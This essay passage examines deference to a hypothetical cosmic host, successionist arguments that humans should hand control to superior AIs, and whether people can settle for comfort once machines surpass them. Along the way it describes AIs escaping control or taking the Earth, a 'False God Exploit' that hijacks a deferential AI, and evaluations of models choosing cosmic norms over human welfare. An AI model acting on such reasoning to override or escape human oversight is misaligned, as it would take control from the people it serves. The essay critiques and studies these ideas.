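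An AI that values every additional galaxy equally would be a dangerous neighbour. Suppose two civilisations want the same hundred galaxies, and the first offers the second thirty of them in return for peace. If the second fights instead, it has a 40% chance of winning all hundred and otherwise gets nothing. If it values every galaxy equally, it fights, because it expects to win forty galaxies on average. If one galaxy would meet nearly all its needs, it does better to accept, because accepting makes it nearly certain to get what it wants and fighting gives it only a 40% chance. An AI with satiable goals could also leave most of the reachable universe to others and still get nearly everything it wants.

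This might be easier to achieve than full alignment. Bostrom suggests that it could be technically simpler to give a superintelligence satiable goals than to make it want everything humans would want. It would also be useful if alignment failed, since an AI that needed only one galaxy might have less reason to take the Earth from us. (It might still take the Earth first, because it is the closest place with anything useful on it.)

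Bostrom leaves open whether the host would want us to solve alignment. It might, since human goals are satiable and the goals of misaligned AIs may not be. But the host could itself consist mostly of AIs that escaped their makers' control. If failures of alignment usually produced the same goal, the existing members might welcome another AI that shared it, however many resources it wanted. If failures produced competing goals, members would probably prefer that we solve it.

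Even a shared goal might not help if each AI's goal is about itself. If every member of the host wants high reward for itself, a new AI with the same goal would be a rival, and the members would prefer an AI that wanted them to get high reward. For similar reasons, Bostrom rejects the argument that whatever we build is fair to the host because it comes from the same distribution as the host's other members. The host may include members that did not come from anything like humans, and its norms may give more weight to some members than to others.

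### Working out norms that nobody has told us

One objection is that we can't follow rules we don't know. Critch (2026) argues in *Schelling goodness and shared morality as a goal* that we can discover some of them by thinking. He uses the idea of a Schelling point, a choice that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. For example, two people who had to meet in Paris without phones would probably both go to the Eiffel Tower.

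Critch imagines asking beings from every plausible kind of civilisation whether stealing is good or bad, when all of them are trying to give the most common answer. He argues that they would say it is bad, because any complex civilisation has parts that need secure resources to do their work, and a norm against taking those resources helps it survive. The same is true of groups of civilisations. It is hard to describe a thriving society whose general rule is that stealing is good. The beings can all see that the case for "bad" is simpler, so each expects the others to give that answer. Critch means only that stealing counts against an action, not that it is never justified.

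Readers raised several problems in the comments on *Schelling goodness and shared morality as a goal*. One said that some civilisations would approve of stealing from outsiders but not from members. Critch replied that groups relate to each other as individuals do within a group, so the same reasoning applies between groups. Another reader asked about civilisations that could never affect each other. The appeal to survival is much weaker there, since a civilisation gains nothing from peace with neighbours it can't meet. Critch expects a better account of causation to remove the difference, but many of the hosts that Bostrom describes are causally isolated in this way.

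A third reader imagined a civilisation of countless AI agents under one central superintelligence. The superintelligence would constantly shut down some agents and take back their resources, as programmers now do with AI coding tools, and it might never think of stealing as a moral issue. Critch suggested that if the centre intervenes often enough, the agents are not really separate beings. That may be true, but then a host made of such minds would have little use for the norm against stealing, which was supposed to be the easiest to derive.

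Simple arguments can also give the wrong answer. Critch gives an example in which 10% of beings answer "good" for a simple reason, 20% answer "bad" for a simple reason, and 70% answer "good" for a reason that is hard to understand. Someone who knew only the simple reasons would guess that most beings answer "bad", although 80% answer "good". Humans may often be in that position when they guess what superior intelligences think.

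Oliver Habryka, another commenter, asked why he should act on such norms rather than on his own considered morality. Critch answered that the norms are one consideration among others, and that recognising a norm is different from obeying it. He also wants Earth to look like a promising partner to other civilisations, so he thinks our behaviour while we develop AI may matter as well as the result.

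If his method works, it supports norms that most people already accept, such as those against stealing and lying. It is less useful for questions on which humans disagree, like how many galaxies to leave for others. If we have no idea whether the host would require an action or forbid it, the two possibilities cancel out, and we should decide as we would have anyway. We have some reason to think that powerful neighbours would favour restraint and keeping agreements, but almost none to think they would favour any particular kind of art or family life.

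### How much deference would permit

If a superintelligence concluded that cosmic norms require it to replace humanity with beings that make better use of the Earth, Bostrom's argument sets no clear limit that would rule out the replacement. The replacement may be right if cosmic norms are part of morality, our horror at it may be a mistake if the host knows better than we do, and refusing may be dangerous if the host is powerful.

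The comparison with guests suggests a limit, since nobody thinks a guest should commit murder because the house rules require it. Bostrom also writes that we can't ignore local norms and may have to act like diplomats when those norms conflict with higher ones. He hopes the higher norms include concern for the weak, but we can't inspect them. The AI would be the one interpreting them, and humans would have no way to tell whether it had made an honest mistake or was using the norms as an excuse.

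Deference would therefore be safer if it could only add restrictions to an AI's behaviour. The AI might leave a galaxy alone because others could have a claim to it, but it could not use the host as a reason to harm people or escape human control. Its designers could give cosmic norms little weight at first, and more if good evidence about those norms appeared. This gives up part of what Bostrom wants, because the AI would refuse some demands that the host might really make.

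### Tests on AI models

In early 2026, *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI* reported an attempt to measure how readily AI models defer to a cosmic host. The author used language models to write 30 stories based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myth. In each story, the model being tested had to choose between an answer that put human welfare first, one that put reducing suffering first and one that followed cosmic norms.

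Some models first read a constitution, a document describing the values they should act on. It began as a 37-clause imitation of an early constitution from the AI company Anthropic. Six AI delegates with different philosophies proposed amendments, and a final step combined them on the assumption that the host had either a 10% or a 90% chance of existing.

Without a constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the cosmic answer 18% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus models did so 3% to 7% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT models 0% to 11%. Gemini's figure rose to 35% with the 90% constitution and fell to about 3% with the 10% one. Claude Opus 4.6 moved only 3 percentage points towards the cosmic answer. Claude Opus 4.5 moved 18 points away from human welfare, but nearly all of that shift was towards reducing suffering.

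A shorter version of the constitution omitted every mention of aliens and simulations, and all the language about human welfare, leaving mainly advice to choose as if setting a policy for many similar agents. Gemini 3 Pro's cosmic answers rose by 25 points, more than with the full version. This suggests that it was responding to the decision theory rather than to the exotic setting. However, the shorter version also dropped a rule that preventing severe suffering comes first, which could also explain the larger rise. In one story where trillions of simulated beings suffer, that rule led several models to abandon the cosmic answer they had given without a constitution.

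These results are weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. Most of the tests ran three times, so a shift of 3 points is about three answers out of 90. AI models wrote both the stories and the constitutions, and the tested models only read the documents, which is not the same as being trained on them. The tests do show that the same instructions can have very different effects on different models, so a developer that simply told its AI to respect cosmic norms could not be sure how the AI would behave.

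The author also had models discuss Bostrom's paper at length. In one conversation, two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 took opposite sides, and the copy that was supposed to be more sympathetic to the host had given up by about the twenty-fourth turn. That model also made the useful objection that aliens and simulators call for different kinds of deference. We might obey powerful aliens out of self-interest, but learning that we were simulated would force us to rethink what our values are about. Gemini warned of a "False God Exploit", in which anyone who can convince a deferential AI that they speak for the host can control it.

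### AI that does not think about aliens

Older advice in AI safety is to build early AI systems that do not model distant superintelligences. An AI that models a hostile mind in enough detail may end up running that mind, which could then try to escape or take control. The AI might also decide that it is probably in a simulation and start serving whoever it imagines is running it. An imagined mind could blackmail the AI by threatening something terrible unless the AI changed its goals. And if the models were detailed enough to be conscious, the AI could create and harm them just by thinking.

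These dangers are hard to dismiss for a system much more capable than its permitted tasks require, though some researchers find them too far-fetched to plan for. Such a system might have enough computing power to run a smaller but hostile mind. An AI could also avoid thinking about aliens without losing much at first, because it doesn't need to understand them to cure diseases or prove theorems. This might be difficult to arrange, though, as a curious and capable system would naturally wonder why we have found no sign of them.

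This advice conflicts with Bostrom's proposal, because a good cosmic citizen has to think about what other civilisations want. It conflicts most with the norms that depend on mutual prediction, which require detailed models of the minds that could make threats. Norms that follow from general reasoning are safer, because an AI can learn not to steal, and to want only a modest share of the universe, without imagining any particular alien. Critch makes the related point that it is healthier to think about a broad range of possible minds than to commit to a specific one.

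The two proposals mostly stop conflicting if they apply at different times. Humans could give early systems satiable goals and cooperative habits, and keep them away from detailed questions about the host until we can check how an AI reasons about those questions. A host that has existed for millions of years could presumably wait. The exception is a simulator that plans to end our world on a fixed date, but we have no idea what it would want us to do before then.

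## The view that humans should give way to superior machines

Bostrom's good cosmic citizen would make room for minds that already exist. Some people think humanity should also make room for superior machines that it builds, because they would be our rightful heirs. The essay *Alignment and succession*, which argues against this view, credits Andrew Critch with naming it successionism and divides it into two claims. The first is that humans should not be steering the future. The second is that a universe of AIs, with no humans or other organic life, could be good and perhaps better than a human future. Someone might accept only the first claim and want a wise AI to govern billions of thriving humans, or accept only the second and still want humans to decide whether to bring about a universe of AIs.

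The idea circulates among people who build AI. Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, describes a recent dinner in Silicon Valley where the host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically.

### Children of the mind

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early case for succession in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He argued that humans inherit culture as well as genes, and that we keep more and more of that culture outside our bodies, in libraries and computers. People still have to maintain it, but in his view, once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next, and our DNA will be "out of a job". Moravec expected the machines to become conscious in much the way humans are. In a 1995 interview archived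 by Elon University, he said that robots would continue us, and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults. In a passage quoted by Blackwell's, he wrote that they would "share our goals and values".

In the plan Moravec set out in *The Age of Robots* (1993), humans at first keep the Earth and live there in comfortable retirement. The robots that support them have no vote, and built-in laws make them want to obey. Anyone who wants to become a superintelligence must give up the legal rights of a human, including the right to live on Earth, and receives enough money to set up a home in space. There, former humans and robot companies whose owners have failed can redesign themselves however they like.

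This plan's weak point is the safety of the people who stay on Earth. Moravec expects the built-in laws to matter less and less in space, because the machines there will keep altering themselves, and he expects space to develop faster than the Earth. He writes that anything that fails to keep up with its neighbours is "likely to be eaten", and that this may routinely happen to humans who leave the Earth too late. Robots on Earth could defend the planet, but they would develop more slowly than the machines in space.

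Hanson borrows Moravec's phrase in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) but is less inclined to control AIs. He thinks the world would be better if people had restrained nuclear energy and genetic engineering less, and that we must free our artificial descendants to adapt to new worlds and choose what they become.

### The next step of the universe

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner who helped found reinforcement learning (training machines by trial and reward), thinks succession is inevitable. In a talk called *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) described AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and said people should embrace it with courage and pride. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he supported this view with four claims: no single authority speaks for humanity or decides how the world should run; researchers will eventually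 work out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton recommends cooperation rather than control. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he wants people and machines to pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he also thinks some AIs may be more like citizens than tools, and that treating powerful ones as slaves would be unethical. He expects superintelligent agents to take several decades, and told an audience in Singapore that the result would be an "unalloyed good", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*.

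Sutton's four steps support a prediction about who will hold power, but not a judgement about who should. The first step is also weaker than it looks, because governments can agree on a single prohibition, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, without agreeing on how to run the world. And cooperation works best when each side has something the other needs and can't simply take. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, quotes Sutton asking whether it would be so bad if cooperation failed and the AIs killed everyone. He argues that humans replaced their own predecessors and that it is arrogant to think our form should last forever. But someone can agree that the human form need not last forever and still object to killing eight billion people.

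Daniel Faggella, who founded the research company Emerj, has been more concerned with which machines deserve to succeed us. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* presents his idea of a "worthy successor", which Samuel, in *Inside the symposium where AI researchers debate creating humanity's 'worthy successor'*, describes as an AI so advanced that humanity would willingly cede control to it. Faggella calls the hope of permanent human rule the "Eternal Hominid Kingdom" and thinks it is unrealistic. He values "potentia", roughly the whole range of powers by which living things survive and grow. He considers human happiness and love a small part of what is possible, and he wants people to create something that can go much further.

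*Alignment and succession* objects that any single measure of value goes wrong when a machine maximizes it. If the measure is complexity, the best universe may be random noise, because nothing is harder to describe. The essay compares Faggella to someone who offers to replace a forest with plastic plants that are greener and "plantier". A commenter replied by describing a better forest that nobody would call plastic, with redwood-sized trees that grow handholds, glowing mushrooms to light the paths and no mosquitoes. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that forests, or people, can't be improved. But the commenter's forest is appealing because someone who loves forests designed it, whereas potentia could keep increasing in ways that no human or machine would enjoy.

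### Welfare and goals

In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs we should be happy to see flourish. By "unaligned", he meant an AI that isn't trying to do what we want. He called such an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, a future under the successor has to be worth more than 90% as much as a future with an aligned AI.

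Christiano distinguished between an AI whose welfare matters and an AI whose goals would be good to achieve. A machine that can suffer deserves kindness even if all it wants is to cover the galaxies with something worthless. He worried that compassionate people would start by arguing for AI welfare and end up arguing that we should be happy with whatever the AI chooses to do. Companies might make this worse by training AIs to seem sympathetic, so that anyone who doubted the AIs looked like a moral monster. He also thought comparing AIs to children was no more accurate than comparing them to corporations. Optimists picture our automated children spreading through space and making strange art, but an automated PepsiCo might equally spread through space to maximise some strange form of profit.

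He still thought some unaligned AIs would be good successors. He guessed, with great uncertainty, that the value of what unaligned AIs do on their own terms would make up for about 25% of what we lose by failing at alignment, and he said more thought might move this estimate to 0% or above 90%.

Even the 25% figure gives little support to handing over on purpose. Let p be the chance that an attempt at alignment succeeds, and suppose that a failed attempt leaves an average unaligned AI in charge. The attempt is then worth

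p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.25.

A successor we deliberately chose would have to be worth more than 0.325 if p is 10%, 0.625 if p is 50%, and 0.925 if p is 90%. An average unaligned AI is worth 0.25, which is always below the threshold. In Riché's optimistic case, it would also be better to keep such an AI from spreading, because the aliens who took its place would do more good.

### The interstellar shuffle

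Christiano's example of a good successor is a civilisation of simulated aliens. He imagined the following way of building an AI:

1. Start a simulation of the Earth.
2. Wait, and restart if necessary, until evolution produces a civilisation with human-level intelligence.
3. When that civilisation is slightly less mature than ours, show it the real world and hand over control.

The aliens would run on computers and think perhaps a thousand times faster than humans do. An ecological disaster couldn't kill them. They would also find alignment easier, because the AIs they built would not be so much faster than they were. A civilisation that faced a 10% risk of extinction might therefore do better to put the aliens in charge.

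If every civilisation did this, each would lose its own planet and wake up in control of another's. Christiano calls this an interstellar shuffle. It seems better for everyone than each civilisation facing a 10% risk of extinction.

A selfish civilisation could cheat by keeping its own planet and also accepting the one that its simulators offered. Christiano proposes testing the aliens before releasing them. The simulators watch what the aliens do when they think they are making the same decision about simulated aliens of their own, and release them only if they would hand over control rather than risk extinction. The aliens must also be selective about whom they hand control to, because a civilisation that trusted anybody might pass the planet to a selfish one. If one civilisation in ten passes, the simulators need about ten attempts.

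An evidential reasoner could accept the trade because being generous is evidence that others will be too. Christiano thinks a causal reasoner might also accept it, since we can't tell whether we are the simulators or the civilisation they are testing. If q is the chance that we are inside the test, being generous is worthwhile when q times the value of release is greater than (1 − q) times the loss from handing over our own world. If the value and the loss are equal, q has to be more than one half. The argument also assumes that the simulators can read our intentions, and that nobody can pass the test by pretending.

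Readers pointed out that the test may be impossible to run properly. A complete simulation of the aliens would have to include the simulations they were running, so we could fully test only civilisations that used less computing power than we did. For any others, we would have to predict their behaviour from a partial simulation, which might be as hard as alignment. Christiano replied that the simulators could run evolution many times and see how the aliens behaved under different conditions. He had already called the whole idea "completely insane" and hideously impractical.

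The example still shows that an unaligned mind could deserve our trust for a reason other than resembling us. These aliens deserve it because they would treat others in our position the way we treat them. Nothing like that is true of the machines companies are building now, which no one has selected for their willingness to give up a planet.

Christiano concluded that even a probably good successor was only a fallback to building an aligned AI. With an aligned AI, people can think for as long as they like and hand over control later. If they hand over first, they may not be able to change their minds.

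### Caring about all minds without trusting every mind

Yudkowsky and Soares say they care about minds of every kind, including ones that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours. They also want humanity to build superintelligence one day. But they object that most possible minds would not care about other minds in return. An AI that did not value variety would probably take every resource it could reach and prevent any other civilisation from arising there. They call it a "cosmic paradox of tolerance" that people who want a universe full of strange and different minds can't give unlimited power to a mind that wants only its own kind of thing.

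In a parable by Soares, an engineer is reassured that an AI's values will at least be complex. The AI then kills everyone, takes apart the stars of young alien civilisations, and fills galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are all different, but nobody is watching them, because the AI has no feelings. This seems a serious problem for any view that treats intelligence or complexity as enough to justify machines succeeding humans.

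*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* replies that low estimates of what unaligned AIs would achieve often come from the stereotype of a machine that only wants to make paperclips. It argues that real AIs might be more conscious than humans, and that human control sets a low standard because few people devote themselves to making the universe as happy as possible. These are good reasons not to assume that what unaligned AIs achieve would have no value. AIs that learn from human writing and feedback also probably won't want something completely random. But they could still want distorted versions of what their makers rewarded, like the AI in Soares's example, whose puppet shows feature vaguely human-shaped creatures.

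Uncertainty about machine consciousness is a reason to keep humans around, since replacing humanity with machines that may feel nothing might end all experience on Earth. Chakrabarti (2025) makes a related argument in an open letter asking future AIs to spare us: surviving humans may eventually build conscious superintelligences, so an unconscious AI that valued this outcome should spare humans at least until then. The same argument applies to human successionists who want conscious heirs.

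### Handing over to a better philosopher

The most developed recent case for giving up control avoids most of these objections. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AIs should make nearly all important decisions, but only once there is strong evidence that they are aligned. They must also be better than the best humans at philosophy, willing to revise their values for good reasons, and otherwise stable in what they want. They should also have done well with smaller responsibilities, such as running a company.

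Bentham's Bulldog thinks such AIs would be wiser, quicker and more virtuous than people, partly because designers can aim at virtue, which evolution did not do. He argues that human advisers with AI help would not be enough, because people often ignore moral conclusions they dislike. For example, many people who decide that eating meat is wrong keep eating it. He compares giving humans a veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

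The case for giving way to AIs depends heavily on how much better their future would be. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future with exactly the right values would be worth more than ten times a sensible compromise between moral theories, which would be worth more than ten times the muddled future humans are likely to create. If the human future is worth 1, the best future is worth over 100. An AI with a 2% chance of achieving the best future and a 98% chance of producing nothing of value would then be a better bet than humans. But if its failures were as bad as the human future is good, the two options would be about equal, since the AI's expected value would be 0.02 × 100 − 0.98 × 1 = 1.02.

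The chess comparison leaves out the main difficulty, which is verifying that the AIs are better at ethics. A beginner can see that Carlsen has won a game, but ethics has no comparably clear result. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better than they are, and promises to say more about verification, but philosophers disagree with each other about most of the questions at issue. The handover is also most valuable where the AI would do something humans find repugnant, which is where humans are least able to tell a moral discovery from a malfunction.

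On Ord's figures, spending a thousand more years on checking would lose only about 3,000 galaxies out of 20 billion. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human control is also risky because people might permanently adopt bad institutions, allow the mistreatment of vast numbers of digital minds, or have to make some decisions faster than they can think. The proposal therefore includes a legal way for humans to take power back if the handover happens early. That would help with an AI that respected the law, but a much stronger AI that had gone wrong could ignore it.

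The proposal is also less radical than it sounds. Humans could keep the solar system while the AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. An AI that did what people would want after enough thought would be aligned. It would be a successor in a stronger sense only if it overruled what people would want even after that thought.

### From intelligence to a right to rule

Those who infer a right to rule from intelligence have to assume that a more intelligent being knows better what is good, will act on this knowledge, and is therefore entitled to decide for everyone else. The first assumption is plausible if there are moral truths that careful thought can find. The second is much weaker. Christiano writes that no law guarantees that greater intelligence brings greater moral value, and the meat-eaters in Bentham's Bulldog's own example don't do what they think is right.

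The third claim would need an argument even if the others were true. A surgeon's skill is a good reason to let her operate on you, but it doesn't entitle her to operate without your consent or to give your house to a better tenant. Bentham's Bulldog points out that we don't let children vote. But adults decide for children mainly for the children's benefit, and only until they grow up. Nobody thinks this permits adults to replace them with cleverer children.

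The inference also has no natural stopping point. If greater intelligence gave a right to replace others, our machines would lose that right as soon as a more intelligent machine appeared, and an older alien civilisation could claim the Earth from both of us. A successionist who prefers our machines to those aliens must rely on something else, such as Moravec's idea that the machines descend from us, a connection that our biological descendants also have.

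Some critics of succession overstate the case for humans. In *The human biological advantage over AI*, Stewart (2025) argues that humans are better qualified to lead the universe because only beings with a central nervous system can feel pain and joy, and a being needs these feelings to understand what its actions do to others. If machines can't feel, that is a strong reason not to leave the universe to them alone. But humans have inflicted a great deal of pain despite feeling it themselves, and a machine might predict the effects of its actions very accurately without feeling anything.

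*Alignment and succession* recommends "a certain territoriality", meaning that people may defend their place in the world without proving that they are the best use of it. The commenter who imagined the better forest asked why an AI couldn't be territorial about the whole reachable universe. It could if wanting something justified taking it. But people have a stronger case for defending the Earth, because they already live here and a machine that wanted it would have to take it from them.

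### Meeting a superior mind and making one

A superior alien civilisation would already exist when we met it. It would have lives and plans that we could damage, and perhaps a fair claim to the places it occupied. A machine that nobody has built has no interests, so refusing to build it wrongs no one. (A total utilitarian would still count the missing happiness as a loss, but that is a reason to create happy minds at some point, not to create any particular machine now.)

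This difference weakens one of Christiano's arguments. He says he would be as uneasy about Earth mistreating the people of Alpha Centauri as about one country mistreating another, and suggests that refusing to build any unaligned AI might be similar, since we would be using the power we have from getting here first. But any people on Alpha Centauri would exist whatever we did. His simulated aliens are a harder case, because they are already living people by the time anyone tests them, and switching them off would be more like killing them than declining to create them.

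Creating a mind also brings responsibilities that encountering one does not. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) argue that if we create AIs that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to keep them from threatening us without mistreating them. Moravec saw no problem with keeping brilliant machines in bondage, because their designers could make them enjoy it. That might prevent suffering, but designers could use the same argument to excuse almost any treatment. Anyone who shares Sutton's dislike of enslaving machines therefore has a reason to delay making machines that could be enslaved.

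An alien civilisation that has lasted for millions of years has at least shown that it can survive its own power, while a new machine has no such record. But if the machine's makers take the time, they can test it, change it and start again, which nobody could do with an alien civilisation.

Sutton might answer that "we" can't decline to build anything, since no one controls all the laboratories. To someone without influence over AI, a superintelligence being built by a competitor might seem much like an approaching alien fleet. The comparison is only partly right, because people still choose the goals the machine is trained to pursue, and governments could still stop them from building it.

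Succession might also happen gradually and by consent. The commenter who described the better forest under *Alignment and succession* also imagined people who know a future AI well, find it kinder and wiser than themselves, and choose to have it succeed them instead of biological children. The commenter asked why we shouldn't agree now if we expect to feel that way in fifty years. One reason not to is that we haven't met these AIs, and don't know whether people would come to love them for what they are or because companies had designed them to be lovable.

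## The view that we can settle for comfort and pleasure

People who shared the Earth with superior machines, or knew of superior aliens, would still have to decide what to do with their lives. They might choose to relax and enjoy a comfortable future, leaving the great discoveries and the settlement of other galaxies to minds better suited to such work.

Three arguments support settling for comfort and pleasure. The first is that more advanced intelligences will do the great work, so we don't have to. The second is that an achievement is worth less if a better mind got there first, while a pleasant experience is worth as much as ever. The third is that we may have found no signs of advanced civilisations because they stop caring about the outside world, in which case they may know something we don't.

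### Leaving the great work to others

If older civilisations are already filling the universe with flourishing lives, perhaps humanity can reasonably stay at home, just as someone who sees three people helping a fallen cyclist may walk on.

The passer-by can walk on because the helpers have reached the cyclist. If aliens discover a cure in a galaxy we will never contact, it won't help patients on Earth, and good lives there won't fill the galaxies near us. The argument therefore fails if nobody else reaches the galaxies near us, and Ord thinks we are probably alone in this region.

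Even near-certainty that others will settle the galaxies we could reach may not justify staying at home. Suppose there is a 99% chance that someone else would settle all 20 billion of them and use them as well as we would. If value grows with the number of galaxies, staying at home still wastes 1% of them on average, or 200 million. Settling them might also require giving up very little comfort. If spacecraft can reproduce themselves, a civilisation could launch a few and then return to a life of comfort and pleasure.

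Relying on others is riskier still if they think the way we do. Say ten civilisations could each settle the same region, and each has a 50% chance of staying at home. The chance that the region stays empty is about 0.1% if they decide independently, but 50% if they all reason alike and reach the same decision. An evidential reasoner who decides to leave the work to others should take that decision as evidence that the others are doing the same.

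Someone who was sure of good replacements would have much less reason to fill galaxies, but that wouldn't be a reason to prefer comfort. Tabarrok concludes from the same premise that we should be bolder, and Soares expects a civilisation that stays weak to be overpowered.

### Experience and achievement

Pleasures such as a warm bath are just as enjoyable if a more intelligent being has already had them. Discovery is different, because people value it partly for being new. They also value it for other reasons, and how far those still apply depends on whether the more intelligent being is on Earth.

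| Reason to make a discovery | If aliens beyond our reach made it first | If a machine on Earth made it first and shared it |
|---|---|---|
| People need the result | As strong as before | Gone |
| Nobody on Earth has done it | As strong as before | Gone |
| Nobody anywhere has done it | Gone | Gone |
| The discoverer comes to understand something | As strong as before | As strong as before |
| The work is enjoyable | As strong as before | Depends on what the person enjoys |

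Distant aliens weaken our reasons to make discoveries very little. Kahane's worry about repeating what others have done applies only to people who want to be first in the whole universe. A more advanced machine on Earth weakens those reasons much more, because nobody needs us to find what it has already published.

Suppose a year of research is worth 3 because people need the result, 3 because it is new, 3 for the understanding it brings and 2 for the enjoyment. The total is 11, which is more than a year of leisure worth 7. Once a machine has published the result, only the understanding and enjoyment remain, worth 5, so leisure is better. But if the understanding is worth 6, the research is still worth 8, more than leisure. So a superior machine does strengthen the case for pleasure, as the argument claims, but whether pleasure becomes the better choice depends on how much it is worth to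 understand something yourself.

Knowing that more advanced intelligences exist may reduce our pleasure. *Authenticity and the Fermi paradox* (Razib, 2010) discusses the psychologist Paul Bloom's thesis that pleasure depends on a sense of authenticity. People who enjoy a painting less after learning that it is a forgery might also enjoy composing less after learning that a machine could write a better piece in a second.

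Even if pleasure were all that mattered, twenty billion galaxies full of pleasant lives would contain far more of it than one planet, so a consistent hedonist should worry about astronomical waste as much as anyone. The argument supports a future centred on pleasure, but keeping that future small would need a separate justification.

### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known reason for doubting that pleasure is enough. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would have good reasons not to plug in for life. He argued that we want to do things, not just feel as if we had done them. We also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating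 in a tank isn't, and we want contact with something deeper than a world that people made up.

Some of this reluctance may just be attachment to the life we already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. About half said they would stay. If everyone cared about reality as much as Nozick's example suggests, far more of them should have wanted to leave. But about half were prepared to give up everything familiar for a real life they knew nothing about.

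Nozick objects to a life of illusion, so his argument does not apply to a modest future in which people have real friends and gardens. It also leaves open whether an achievement has to be new. Someone in Nozick's experience machine only seems to write a novel, but someone who works through a theorem that a computer proved last year really does work through it.

The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) gives an example from his childhood in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and looked at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6. By experimenting, he found that if you start with nth powers and keep taking differences, you always end up with the same number repeated, and that number is n! (for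 cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). Mathematicians had known this for centuries, but having discovered it himself helped him understand it much better when his teachers reached the topic.

A defender of comfort could reply that the discovery was valuable only as training for a career that machines may soon make unnecessary. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that we should care about understanding how the world works because it is part of what makes life meaningful and because people who lack it can't work out which questions to ask. He considers the second reason deeper, but a superintelligence would weaken it, since it might know what we need better than we do. The case for understanding things ourselves would then rest on meaning. Most people who have enjoyed solving a problem will find that case plausible, but nobody has shown how to weigh meaning against a great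 deal of pleasure.

### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players were among the first experts to see machines surpass them. Lee Sedol, who turned professional at 12 and won 14 major international titles, lost a five-game match to Google's program AlphaGo in March 2016, winning only the fourth game. He retired three years later. He told the Korean reporter 연 (2026), in *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력* (roughly, "A life in Go shaken by AlphaGo"), that he had learned Go as an art, which shouldn't have right answers, and that AI had given everyone an answer sheet. He had hoped to inspire people by showing them new ways to play, and his work lost its meaning once he had to follow the machines instead.

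So a superior machine can remove most of the point of an activity for someone who mainly wants to lead the way. But Lee Sedol did not settle for comfort afterwards. *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo* (Lee Yoon-seo, The Korea Herald, 2026) reports that Lee Sedol has lectured at universities, designed board games and appeared on television. In his latest series, he tries jobs that AI can't yet do, such as washing the windows of tall buildings and delivering yogurt drinks. He said that he was still looking for his main occupation, and that he would certainly play AlphaGo again if he could go back to 2016.

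Other professionals kept playing, and they improved. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and three colleagues analyzed more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the program's preferred move, and counted a smaller difference between the two as a better decision. Decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that were new to the historical record, and the new moves were more often good.

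The study partly measures how closely people play like the machines, because a program judges the play. A move new to human games could also be one the player had seen a program make. The benefits may also be uneven. Lee Sedol said in a lecture covered by 서울신문's *'알파고 대국' 10주년 맞은 이세돌 "상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해"* (2026) that AI had widened the skill gap because the top players make better use of it.

Contests between people and programs still make news. In July 2026 the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, became the first human to win a series against the program KataGo, according to PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. (A short series says little about who is stronger, especially if the human starts with an advantage.)

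People can keep learning and inventing after a machine surpasses them, as Go players have. But Go is a poor guide to what will happen in science, because nobody ever needed the result of a game. Scientists could lose the chance to be the best, as Go players did, and also the sense that the world needs their answers.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians may already be losing that. In May 2026 an OpenAI system disproved the unit distance conjecture, a result worthy of the top journals. On 8 September the company announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the question was whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point at which the equations break down. The solution shows that it can, with a computer-checked proof.

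Three days later, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They argue that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. The proxy used to work well because anyone who solved a famous problem almost certainly had new ideas, which other mathematicians would discuss and simplify until a student could learn them from a textbook. AI companies now produce solutions so quickly that this process may break down. The signatories accept that AI could also speed up understanding, depending on how people use it.

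*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) explains how mathematicians can get an answer without understanding it. The paper distinguishes a logical proof, which a machine can check step by step, from an intelligible proof, which gives people ideas that they can grasp, explain to each other and use elsewhere. Until recently, nobody could produce a long logical proof without first having the ideas. De Toffoli and Duede think that OpenAI has given mathematicians an answer, but perhaps not yet a solution in the full sense.

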